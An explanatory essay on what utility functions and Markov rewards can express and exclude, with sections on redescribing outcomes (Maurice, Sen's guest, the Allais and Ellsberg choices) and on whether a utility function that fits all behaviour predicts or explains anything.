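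Such a person violates the continuity axiom, since no gamble between the dry walk and the accident is exactly as good as the bus. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other axioms still have a kind of expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the lists are compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough in the accident case, one for safety and one for everything else. For choices without chance, Chipman (1960) showed in *The Foundations of Utility* that such lists can represent any transitive ranking of any set of options, though some rankings need infinitely long ones.

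### Rewards that depend only on the present

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is the *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's present situation, or *state*, its action there, and sometimes the next state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting this hypothesis means excluding goals that can't be compared, or that have no common measure, because a single reward can't represent them.

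Markov rewards can fit many people's behaviour. For the commuter who decides by the colour of the sky, the trivial utility function is already a Markov reward, with the sky as the state. More generally, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that every policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise is optimal under some Markov reward.

But suppose she alternates between walking and taking the bus, whatever the weather. On two grey mornings in a row, she is in the same state but does different things. With a Markov reward, the value of walking on a grey morning depends on the reward for it and on what may follow, and yesterday's journey affects neither. Her behaviour can therefore be optimal only if walking and taking the bus are equally good. Walking every day would then be just as good, so Omega can fit her behaviour only weakly.

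Behaviour like this can still have a goal. Suppose a parent gives one sweet a day to one of two children and wants the child with fewer sweets to have as many as possible. The parent has to remember who got the last one. Skalse and Abate use the same structure, with two kinds of reward instead of two children, to show that the best policy may depend on what the agent has already collected.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* goes beyond fitting one policy. It starts from a set of acceptable policies and looks for a Markov reward under which each of them earns more than every policy outside the set. Such a reward exists for some sets. If the commuter finds any day acceptable on which she walks at least one way, a reward of 1 for each walk works, because only taking the bus both ways earns 0. The acceptable policies must be allowed to earn different totals, though, because any Markov reward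 that gave all three the same total would also give that total to taking the bus both ways.

The paper's main example of failure has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose each action in exactly one of the states. The commuter, for example, has to walk one way and take the bus the other, in either order. Let *w* and *b* be the rewards for walking and for taking the bus home. Walking in and taking the bus home must beat walking both ways. The morning's reward is the same in both, so *b* > *w*. Taking the bus in and walking home must beat taking the bus both ways, so *w* > *b*. No rewards satisfy both conditions, even if the evening counts for less than the morning. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. A reward that makes all four directions equally good can't penalise changing between them.

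Such failures are common even in small cases. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The paper also proves that each of several environments can have a suitable reward even when no single reward works in all of them.

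### What has to be true of the preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences among gambles over histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over histories exists. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history.

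For a reward that requires no memory, they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* has to be

u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*),

where r(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. If two histories begin with the same step, r(*t*) cancels out when we compare them, and the difference between their continuations is multiplied by γ(*t*). A shared beginning can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations or wipe it out, but never reverse it. The commuter who has to walk exactly one way breaks this rule, because she prefers the bus home after walking in and prefers walking home after taking the bus in. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and the proof also exists in a form that a computer can check.

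*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes one other kind of failure, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so both earn the same total under any reward. Bowling and colleagues treat this kind differently, excluding it by assuming that policies which produce the same histories are equally good. Anyone interested in a person's whole policy, including choices the person will never face, may not want to accept that assumption.

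Skalse and Abate study complete rankings of policies instead of sets. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of an agent with several rewards to balance only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out putting one reward strictly first or maximising whichever reward is lowest. They also discuss instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which Markov rewards typically can't express either.

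### Adding a memory

Much of the excluded behaviour fits a utility function once the state records the relevant part of the past. If the commuter's state in the evening includes how she got to work, Omega can reward her for taking the bus home after she walked in, and for walking home after she took the bus in. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this with a *reward machine*, which keeps track of which parts of a task the agent has finished. In one example, the agent gets rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in a fixed order.

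*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total of rewards to the state and proves that, for a broad class of objectives, some policy that uses only this enlarged state does at least as well as any policy that uses the full history.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why an agent might need such a record. The agent makes several attempts, and only the best one counts. A safer action nearly always pays 1/2, and a riskier one pays 1 a quarter of the time. Say there are two attempts and the safer action fails 10% of the time. The best plan is to take the safer action first, then the riskier one if the first attempt paid and the safer one again if it didn't. Its expected score is 0.6075. A plan fixed in advance can achieve at most 0.5875, by taking the safer action first and the riskier one second.

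Omega could also keep several rewards instead of one. For the commuter, it could count walks and bus rides separately and accept any day on which both counts reach 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of policies that don't randomise.

None of these methods is best for everything. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards and reward machines. Some can express everything that less expressive ones can, but the researchers suspect that current techniques can't optimise them in general. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that the five-axiom result also depends on how one derives preferences about policies from preferences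 about histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if, from some point on, its histories are always better. Abel and Ho regard this as one natural choice among several that researchers have yet to explore.

What a person's behaviour can rule out therefore depends on what utility may depend on and on what else we require of it:

| Utility may depend on | Further requirement | Behaviour excluded |
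|---|---|---|
| The option taken | The option taken scores highest | Taking A over B, B over C and C over A |
| The goods bought | More of any good scores higher | Purchases that violate GARP, such as the shopper's |
| The prize | A gamble scores the average of its prizes | The Allais choices; refusing any risk of a disaster, however small |
| The amounts of two continuous goods | One number for each bundle, in order of preference | Ranking by one good and using the other only to break ties |
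| The present state and action | Rewards add up, and the policy scores higher than any other | Acting differently in the same state because of the past |
| The option taken and the menu | The option taken scores highest | None, unless the person chooses at random |
| The whole history | The policy scores higher than any other on average | Only choosing at random |

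## Who decides what counts as the same outcome?

Omega can fit a utility function even to someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, provided that taking A instead of B counts as a different outcome from taking A instead of C. *Fine individuation* means counting outcomes as different because of how, when or from which options a person chose them. It can remove any apparent violation of the axioms, which seems justified in some cases but looks like cheating in others.

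### Maurice, the polite guest and the mother

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering.

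No three numbers fit these choices. Maurice has an explanation, though, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, finds fairly reasonable. Turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly, while turning them down for Rome would merely be cultured. Maurice is therefore ranking four outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, without being a coward | 3 |
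| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, and being a coward | 0 |

Each of his choices now goes to the higher number.

In a 1993 example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. The first choice requires the small slice to have a higher utility than the medium one, and the second requires the reverse. But the guest is being polite, and always takes the second-largest slice. If the outcomes are described as "the largest slice on the plate", "the second-largest" and so on, the guest chooses the same outcome both times.

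In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays away when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. The textbook scheme of acts and states can handle this without special treatment, since tea with a cocaine user and tea with anyone else are outcomes of the same act in different states of the world.

In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. If we describe an outcome only by who gets the treat, the toss can't be strictly best, because its expected utility is an average of the utilities of giving the treat to each child. But if a treat given after a fair toss has a utility of 1 and a treat given without one has a utility of 0, she should toss. She also has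 no reason to toss again when the losing child complains, because the treat has already been fairly awarded.

### Why choices alone can't show a violation

Filipović also describes an investor called Herb, who wants only the best return on his shares. Herb buys Fiat rather than Renault, Renault rather than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen rather than Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. This seems irrational, but Omega can fit a utility function to Herb's choices, as it can to any circular choices, by letting Fiat's utility depend on which other shares are on offer.

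This is a serious problem for followers of David Hume, who hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. If every combination counts as rational, they can't call any preferences irrational. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, is sympathetic to Hume's view and wants decision theory to be an account of practical rationality. He has to deal with the fact that no behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences.

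To see why, suppose every outcome includes the menu. Someone choosing between A and B then compares "A instead of B" with "B instead of A". The choices between B and C and between C and A each compare a different pair of outcomes. No outcome appears in more than one choice, so the three choices never form a chain that transitivity could apply to. A chain would require a choice between, say, "A instead of B" and C, but someone who takes A when the alternative is C gets "A instead of C".

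People make their choices one after another, so a change of taste can also explain an apparently intransitive series of choices. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that this explanation is always available.

### Asking the person

Dreier's remedy is to ask what distinctions the person was making. Maurice could have been avoiding cowardice, but that doesn't show that he was. If he hadn't noticed that his choices form a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences really are intransitive.

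Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", but he can imagine doing so. His preferences are transitive if he would stay at home were it not cowardly to turn down the mountains. Dreier calls preferences of this kind *non-practical*, because nobody can act on them directly.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this may be the wrong question. His character Mauricette chooses in the same circle as Maurice. She prefers the mountains to staying at home because she loves skiing, and she likes Rome even more. But she would be homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so given that choice she stays. Asking her about home reveals nothing, because she prefers the mountains to home in any case. She instead divides Rome into two outcomes, according to whether she could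 have stayed at home.

An interviewer who doesn't know this in advance may have to ask about every pair of outcomes. If each outcome includes the two-option menu it was chosen from, three options give six outcomes and fifteen pairs. Only three of these pairs can be real choices, so the person has to imagine the other twelve. With ten options, the person has to imagine 3,960 choices.

Herb poses a different difficulty because he may pass the test. He may well say that he prefers Fiat to Volkswagen as long as he imagines it as "Fiat when the alternative is Renault". Filipović concludes that the test is too weak. A follower of Hume could reply that Herb is odd but consistent, and that people who admit the menu made no difference to them still fail the test.

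Either way, the evidence now comes from what people say about choices they can't make. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think this can work for cake and tea, but not for the Allais choices, where people may not understand the distinction they're asked about. Omega could predict Maurice's answer, but to use it as evidence, Omega would have to treat it as a true report of his preferences. If Omega treats the answer as one more action, it can assign a utility of 1 to whatever he says.

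### Counting only the differences that matter

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. We could also keep outcomes without such a difference separate but require the person to be indifferent between them, which has the same effect. If it really is cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home, Maurice can count that as a separate outcome. Herb isn't allowed to divide Fiat in two, assuming its return doesn't depend on what else he could have bought, so he is irrational after all.

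This rule requires somebody to decide what it is rational to care about, but decision theory is supposed to take people's aims as given. Broome accepts that the rule involves a value judgement, and he argues that Hume's followers can't avoid making one. They must either call some preferences irrational in themselves or admit that consistency rules out no pattern of choice.

The judgement may also be hard to make. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly because he refused to visit real ones. We can't use transitivity to decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat this as a different outcome, because we have to know which outcomes are different before we can apply transitivity. Opinions about what is cowardly also vary from place to place, so two people could make the same choices for the same reasons and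 only one of them be rational.

Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose the commuter pays an extra penny to get the left-hand tin of soup instead of an identical one on the right. If we decide that it is irrational to care which tin she gets, Broome's rule gives both tins the same utility, so by paying she fails to maximise utility. But paying was the best way to get what she wanted. Schwarz would give the left-hand tin a higher utility and criticise the desire separately. This describes her better, because it distinguishes wanting something strange from failing to pursue what she wants.

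Schwarz accepts that there is then no limit on redescription. In his view, economists and philosophers use "utility" for different things. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they let utility depend on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how any goals and beliefs lead to action, and for any behaviour there could be someone whose only goal is to behave that way.

Even so, Schwarz has found one problematic goal, wanting only *not* to maximise expected utility. Suppose someone with this goal must choose between two acts. If one had the higher expected utility, choosing the other would satisfy the desire, so the other should have had the higher expected utility. The two must therefore be equal, but then either choice maximises expected utility, so the desire can never be satisfied.

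### Can a redescription explain a choice?

Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription to remove the contradiction between a choice and an axiom, but also to cover every relevant outcome, connect with what decision theorists already know, and show why the axiom leads to the puzzling choice. Many redescriptions remove the contradiction only because the axiom no longer applies to the redescribed choice.

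They make this complaint about Sen's guest. Under the axiom at stake, someone who takes an option from a menu should still take it when other options are removed. One formal treatment adds a politeness rule that forbids certain slices, and restates the axiom to cover only permitted ones. The medium slice is forbidden when it is the largest, so the restated axiom does not apply to the guest's choice. However, describing slices by their rank seems to work better than Baccelli and Mongin allow. The guest takes the second-largest slice from a plate of three and also from a plate of two, as the axiom requires.

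The Allais choices are harder. In the usual redescription, someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing 1B regrets giving up a guaranteed $1 million, but feels no such regret after choosing 2B, because 2A would probably have paid nothing anyway. Suppose "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −2, plain nothing has 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.2. Then 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.99, while 2A is worth 0.11 and 2B is worth 0.12, so the popular choices, 1A and 2B, both maximise expected utility.

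But a person who feels regret should also regret choosing 1A or 2A if one of tickets 2–11 comes up, because the other gamble would have paid $5 million. The explanation fails once we include every regret. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and a person has nothing to regret if one of those tickets comes up, because both gambles in a pair pay the same on them. The possible regrets are therefore the same in both choices, so someone who takes 1A to avoid regret should also take 2A. Baccelli and Mongin mention one theory of regret that does produce the Allais choices, but it assumes that the two gambles use separate draws.

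Disappointment is more promising, because it compares a prize with the average payoff of the same gamble. That average is $1.39 million for 1B and $0.5 million for 2B, so winning nothing is more disappointing after 1B. Suppose each dollar by which a prize falls short of the average cancels out $1.10 of winnings. In millions, the average scores are then:

| Gamble | Average winnings | Average shortfall | Score |
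|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.39 | 0.361 | 0.993 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| 2B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

This gives 1A and 2B, as Allais described. (Baccelli and Mongin instead choose the gamble with the better worst case, but that rule favours 2A, whose worst case is less disappointing.) Baccelli and Mongin conclude that disappointment can explain the choices only if we give up the axiom, because changing what tickets 12–100 pay changes how disappointing ticket 1 is. On Schwarz's view, the axiom still holds. Each score is an average over finely described outcomes, such as "nothing, from a gamble that paid $1.39 million on average", and so is an expected utility.

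Baccelli and Mongin most favor a redescription of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite.

The solution is to separate uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. Suppose the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black-black, black-yellow, yellow-black or yellow-yellow. Each bet's score is the average, across these four possible urns, of the square root of its chance of winning. Red scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. Taking square roots penalises bets whose chances depend on what is in the urn, which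 accounts for both choices. The outcomes are still just sums of money, but this method describes the uncertainty differently and slightly changes the rule for choosing, which is no longer strictly expected utility.

### Prizes that mention their own lottery

Richard Kennaway, a commenter on LessWrong, raised a technical objection to describing outcomes very finely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires that every outcome can be a prize in any gamble, with any probability. But "a million dollars received for certain" can't be a prize in a gamble that pays out half the time, and "home when the alternative is Rome" can't appear on a menu that offers only home and the mountains. When the description of an outcome includes the gamble or menu it came from, many of the comparisons the theorem requires are impossible.

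Which outcomes count as the same affects what the utilities mean. The bus got a utility of 0.6 because the commuter was indifferent between it and a 60% chance of a dry walk. If a dry walk won in a gamble counts as a different outcome from an ordinary dry walk, we can't learn anything about ordinary dry walks from her answer.

Kennaway applied the objection to the trivial utility function. If one history scores 1 and another scores 0, then according to the theorem, a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second should be worth 0.6. But if someone offers the commuter a gamble, accepting it becomes part of her history, and every history scores either 1 or 0, so hers can't score 0.6. Kennaway concluded that the trivial function isn't a utility function in the theorem's sense.

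The scores themselves are consistent, because a gamble the commuter accepts on Monday happens within a history, while a gamble between two complete histories is outside both. Omega can score a history in which she gambles as 1 and still value a 60% chance of that history at 0.6. The proof that the trivial function fits her policy needs only averages like this, not the theorem.

However, nobody can offer her a choice between gambles over her complete histories, so Omega can't use the theorem to justify its numbers unless it relies on non-practical preferences, as Dreier does. The standard theory also relies on such preferences. Filipović notes that Leonard Savage's version requires preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, and people rarely get to choose such acts.

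### Descriptions that another choice could refute

Kogelmann argues that an account of outcomes should keep the axioms plausible but possible to violate. Mamou proposes settling the description first. A separate theory would identify everything the person cares about, and we would then use decision theory to check their choices under that description. This makes violations possible, but it leaves the difficult part to a theory that nobody has yet worked out. Filipović points out that Herb cares about the menu, so a description of everything he cares about would include it.

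Broome's rule also leaves the theory testable once we agree on what it is rational to care about. But if someone then violates an axiom, we can always say that the agreement was wrong rather than the theory. Dreier's questions test what people say rather than what they choose.

A more useful restriction is to allow only details that can turn up in other choices. This is close to the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to separate outcomes by the properties that a person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it differs much from asking people about their preferences, but the difference is important for testing. If Sen's guest wants the second-largest slice, we can bring out a plate of four and predict which one the guest will take. We couldn't make that prediction if we only had a separate utility for each slice on each plate we had already seen.

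The same goes for Maurice. If he climbed a mountain last week and no longer thinks that refusing another would be cowardly, he should now stay at home. If he goes mountaineering anyway, cowardice wasn't the explanation, or wasn't all of it. Even Herb could give a testable reason. In one variation, Filipović has him expect Italian car makers to do worse than German ones because of the countries' history in the Second World War. The reason is silly, but we could check it by offering him shares in another Italian company and another German one. But the outcome "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" can occur only in the choice it was introduced to explain.

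If we fix a list of such properties before the person chooses, Omega can no longer be sure of finding a utility function that fits.

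## Does a function that fits everything predict or explain anything?

If Omega can describe outcomes in any way, it can always give the commuter a utility function that fits everything the commuter does. The LessWrong commenters Richard Kennaway and Tim Tyler disagreed about whether such a function is worth having.

In the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kennaway objected that giving 1 to what happens and 0 to everything else "is not a model of anything". With a real model, we would first work out the utility of each act, then predict that the person will choose the act with the highest utility. The trivial function reverses this order, because we have to know which act the person chooses before we can assign the utilities.

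Tyler's wrapper seems to avoid this because it runs a model of the agent, but the model alone determines the act. Once it has produced "take the bus", assigning the utilities and picking the higher one changes nothing. Kennaway compared these steps to a cog that spins without driving anything. The same method gives a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

Tyler replied that the extra steps make the wrapper a utility maximiser, so the proof that every computable agent has an equivalent utility maximiser needs them. He also thought that putting all agents in the same form would "let you compare and contrast different agents", such as a human and a machine. Another participant asked twice for a case where the conversion had helped. Tyler mentioned only that it was general and that he had found it enlightening to think of himself as a utility maximiser.

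Kennaway is right about prediction, and Tyler is right about the proof. If someone claims that all utility maximisers behave in a certain way, the construction is a quick way to find a counterexample. It is much less useful for comparing people, such as the commuter and her neighbour who always takes the bus. On clear mornings, her function gives 1 to walking and his gives 0. From this we learn only that they travel differently on clear mornings, which we could already see from their actions. We can't work out whether he slightly prefers the bus or can't stand walking, because any two different utilities are exactly 1 apart.

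### Acting as if

Economists often use utility functions without claiming that anyone calculates them. The best-known defence of this is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman's example is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he were measuring the angles and solving the equations of motion, though he may know no mathematics. We can predict his shots by solving the equations ourselves. Friedman held that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

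This defence doesn't help the trivial function, which doesn't predict anything. The equations give the player's shot for an arrangement of balls that nobody has seen, whereas the trivial function has to be given the shot first. Friedman also thought that theories are partly a language, a filing system for facts with no factual content of its own, which is roughly what Tyler was offering.

One of the LessWrong commenters defended economics on grounds like Friedman's, pointing out that it correctly predicts shortages when governments cap prices. But predictions like this depend on assumptions about what people want, such as that buyers would rather pay less. They don't follow just from the claim that people maximise something.

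In *Utility Maximization Is an Unfalsifiable and Inadequate Explanation of Human Behavior*, Hodgson argues that the bare claim that people maximize utility explains nothing, because it identifies no particular cause. It is equally true of rats, fish and cars. Hodgson accepts that the claim can be useful for building models, and says it is not a tautology, because it could be false. In the strict sense, it is false of the commuter who decides as if by tossing a coin in her head. But some utility function fits whatever she does, so nobody could discover that it is false by watching her.

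### What a single ranking leaves out

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) objected to defining people's interests as whatever their choices maximise. On that definition everyone is self-interested, including people who give away all they own. Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others. You act from *sympathy* when another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so relieving it benefits you too. You act from *commitment* when you help because you think you should, even if you expect to be worse off. Both may lead to the same donation, and the trivial function gives that donation a 1 in either case.

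Sympathy and commitment can lead to the same donation but to different behaviour elsewhere. A person moved only by sympathy could feel better by throwing the charity's letter away unread, which wouldn't achieve anything for a person moved by commitment. Friedman could reply that he only wanted to predict the donation, but an economist who ignores the difference may predict the first donation correctly and get the next one wrong.

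Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually do. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". *Rational Fools* proposes a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings, so that a man who prefers the bus might wish he were someone who preferred to walk.

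In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes Sylvester, who would like to be a dentist, a poet and rich. He decides that being a rich dentist would make him happiest overall. He then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice, and regrets the money and the cruises he will miss. If we conclude from the poetry that his priorities have changed, and revise them this way after everything he does, nothing he does can ever conflict with them. We would also lose the most important fact about Sylvester, which is that he is acting against his own plan.

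### What an informative function saves

A utility function is more useful when it replaces a long list of choices with a short list of numbers. By Rohin Shah's count, recording which option a person takes from every pair of *N* options requires *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries. If the choices are transitive, we can rank the options instead, which takes only *N* entries. Once we add gambles, there are infinitely many choices, even with three outcomes, but *N* utilities are still enough if the person's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

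The entries differ in size, because a choice from a pair is one of two possibilities while a place in a ranking is one of many. A fairer comparison counts bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to write everything down. For ten options, listing the choice from every pair takes 45 bits, while a ranking takes 22. For a hundred options, the choices take 4,950 bits and a ranking takes 525.

We can also use utilities to predict choices we haven't recorded. The commuter's utilities were 10 for a dry walk, 6 for the bus and 0 for a wet walk, and we got the 6 from her answer to a single question. From these numbers we can predict that she will walk when the chance of rain is below 40% and take the bus when it is above 40%. Suppose one bus in ten starts breaking down, which she finds as bad as a wet walk. The bus is then worth 5.4, so she should walk whenever the chance of rain is below 46%.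 If she takes the bus when the chance is 20%, we have her utilities wrong.

The trivial function is longer than a list of her actions, because it has two numbers for every history and the list has one entry per history. It doesn't help with the unreliable bus either, because a breakdown creates new histories, and Omega has to find out what she would do in each one before it can fill in the numbers.

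### Scoring a theory that allows everything

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of *predictive success* that takes account of how much a theory allows (Cueva, 2026, *Theory as Data Compression*). The *hit rate*, *r*, is the share of observations that fit the theory. The *area*, *a*, is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. Predictive success is *r* − *a*.

One theory is that people choose from each pair of options according to a ranking. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of choices match a ranking, so the area is 0.75 and the theory scores only 0.25 even if everyone fits it. With ten options, the area is about one ten-millionth, so the theory scores almost 1 if everyone fits it. People who chose by tossing coins would match a ranking 75% of the time with three options and almost never with ten, so the theory's average score would be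 0 in both cases.

The theory that everyone maximises some utility function over histories fits any record of choices, so *r* = 1. It also allows every possible record, so *a* = 1, and its score is 0. A theory that allows no records fits nobody and also scores 0.

Omega's function for one particular commuter can score much higher. Over ten mornings there are 1,024 possible sequences of walks and bus rides. If Omega picks one sequence in advance and she follows it, *r* is 1 and *a* is 1/1,024, so the score is 0.999. But Omega would have got the same score by listing her actions in advance, without any utilities. A neighbour who watches her for ten mornings and then writes down a trivial function scores 0, because the same method would have fitted any of the 1,024 sequences, which makes its area 1.

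A more modest theory can score well without anyone knowing her choices in advance. Suppose the utility of a journey depends only on how she travels and whether the sky is clear, and walking and taking the bus never tie. That leaves four rules: always walk, always take the bus, walk only when it is clear, or walk only when it is grey. If both kinds of sky occur during the ten mornings, the theory allows four of the 1,024 possible sequences. If she follows one of them, the theory scores 0.996.

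Selten subtracted the area rather than dividing by it because, with *r* − *a*, the highest-scoring theory allows exactly those outcomes that are more common than average. With *r*/*a*, it would allow only the most common outcome, and with (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), it would allow everything except the rarest.

Cueva's own measure is the share of the description that a theory saves. It also gives 0 to a theory that allows everything, but a positive score is harder to get. Suppose 80% of people match a ranking of three options. The ranking theory then scores 0.05 on Selten's measure and about −0.08 on Cueva's. The second score is negative because specifying one of six patterns takes nearly as long as specifying one of eight, and the people who don't fit make the description longer. Cueva found the same disagreement in data from an experiment on cooperation, where the best theory of this type had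 positive predictive success but lengthened the description.

A close fit can even favour the wrong theory. Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of valuations of 50 gambles, using expected utility with two adjustable parameters and some random error. The alternative theory, also with two parameters, adjusts probabilities instead of utilities. Two standard methods that penalise theories for their number of parameters chose expected utility only 48% of the time, because the alternative was flexible enough to fit the errors as well. A method that penalised each theory for the range of data it could fit chose expected utility 99% of the time.

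### Near misses

Selten's measure counts only exact fits. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* why this can be misleading. Suppose two theories predict a pair of quantities, each between 0 and 1. One theory predicts that the second quantity is always larger than the first. The other divides the square of possible results into a fine checkerboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory allows half of the possibilities, so Selten's measure gives them the same area. But every white square is next to a black one, so the checkerboard theory is never far wrong.

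Their alternative, *restrictiveness*, takes near misses into account. They generate random data sets, fit the theory to each one as closely as possible, and divide the theory's average error by that of a simple baseline. A theory that can fit everything gets 0, and one that does no better than the baseline gets 1. The checkerboard gets about 0.02 and the other theory about 0.30. They combine this with *completeness*, which measures how well the theory fits real data, where 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means as well as any theory could.

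Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to data on how much 179 people thought each of 25 gambles was worth. A version of prospect theory, in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little, had a completeness of 0.95, while a theory based on people's dislike of disappointment scored only 0.27. But prospect theory was also less restrictive, at 0.28 compared with 0.47 for the disappointment theory. Because it could also come fairly close to fitting most random data in which better gambles always had higher values, its success on the real data is less impressive than it seems from completeness alone.

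The equivalent of the trivial function here would be a table with a freely chosen value for each gamble. It would have a completeness of 1 and a restrictiveness of 0. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer restrictive theories, other things being equal, because a flexible one may pick up peculiarities of one data set that don't carry over to another.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests theories using parameters drawn from the range that earlier research suggests, instead of fitting them to the data. On gambles from the same experiment, prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility keeps 85%, and the disappointment theory keeps 3%. The trivial function would keep none, because its numbers come entirely from the choices it is supposed to fit.

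### In the person or in the description?

Suppose we have found a short utility function that correctly predicts the commuter's new choices. It might describe something inside her, or only summarise what she does. Samir Okasha's 2016 paper *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* compares these two views. On the *behaviourist* view, which is more common among economists, utilities only represent preferences. Saying that the bus has a utility of 6 just describes how she would choose between the bus and various gambles. On the *mentalist* view, which is more common among philosophers, utilities are psychologically real. They measure something like how strongly she wants each outcome, and help to cause her choices.

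For a behaviourist, it is circular to say that she takes the bus because it has the highest utility, since the bus has the highest utility only because she would take it. On this view, the trivial function is as true as any other that fits, though usually much longer. For a mentalist, a function can fit perfectly and still be false. The trivial function would be true only of someone who wanted to follow the exact policy it encodes for its own sake.

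Okasha argues that the mentalist view is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviourist view when deciding how people ought to choose. Suppose the commuter's desire for the bus is halfway between her desires for the two walks. A mentalist might then give the bus a utility of 5, but the commuter dislikes uncertainty, so she chooses as if it were 6. Her preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, even though she isn't maximising the average strength of her desires. If obeying the axioms is enough to make her rational, a mentalist needs some other argument to show that she should choose differently.

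In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between the two views against an example from fellow philosopher Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem. In the example, Martians much like Omega are so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from physics alone, without needing to think of us as having beliefs or desires. This might suggest that beliefs and desires are only a convenience for less intelligent observers.

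Dennett replied that the Martians could miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He could have moved his fingers differently or used other words with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these ways of placing the order have in common, they have missed the pattern, even though every prediction was correct.

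The trivial function misses the same pattern. If the broker dials with his right hand, it gives 1 to that and 0 to both dialling with his left hand and not placing the order at all. Kennaway made a similar point against Tyler, arguing that agents vary their actions to produce the perceptions they want. For example, a driver in a gusty wind keeps turning the wheel to stay in the middle of the lane. The wheel's movements look irregular, but the car's position in the lane hardly changes.

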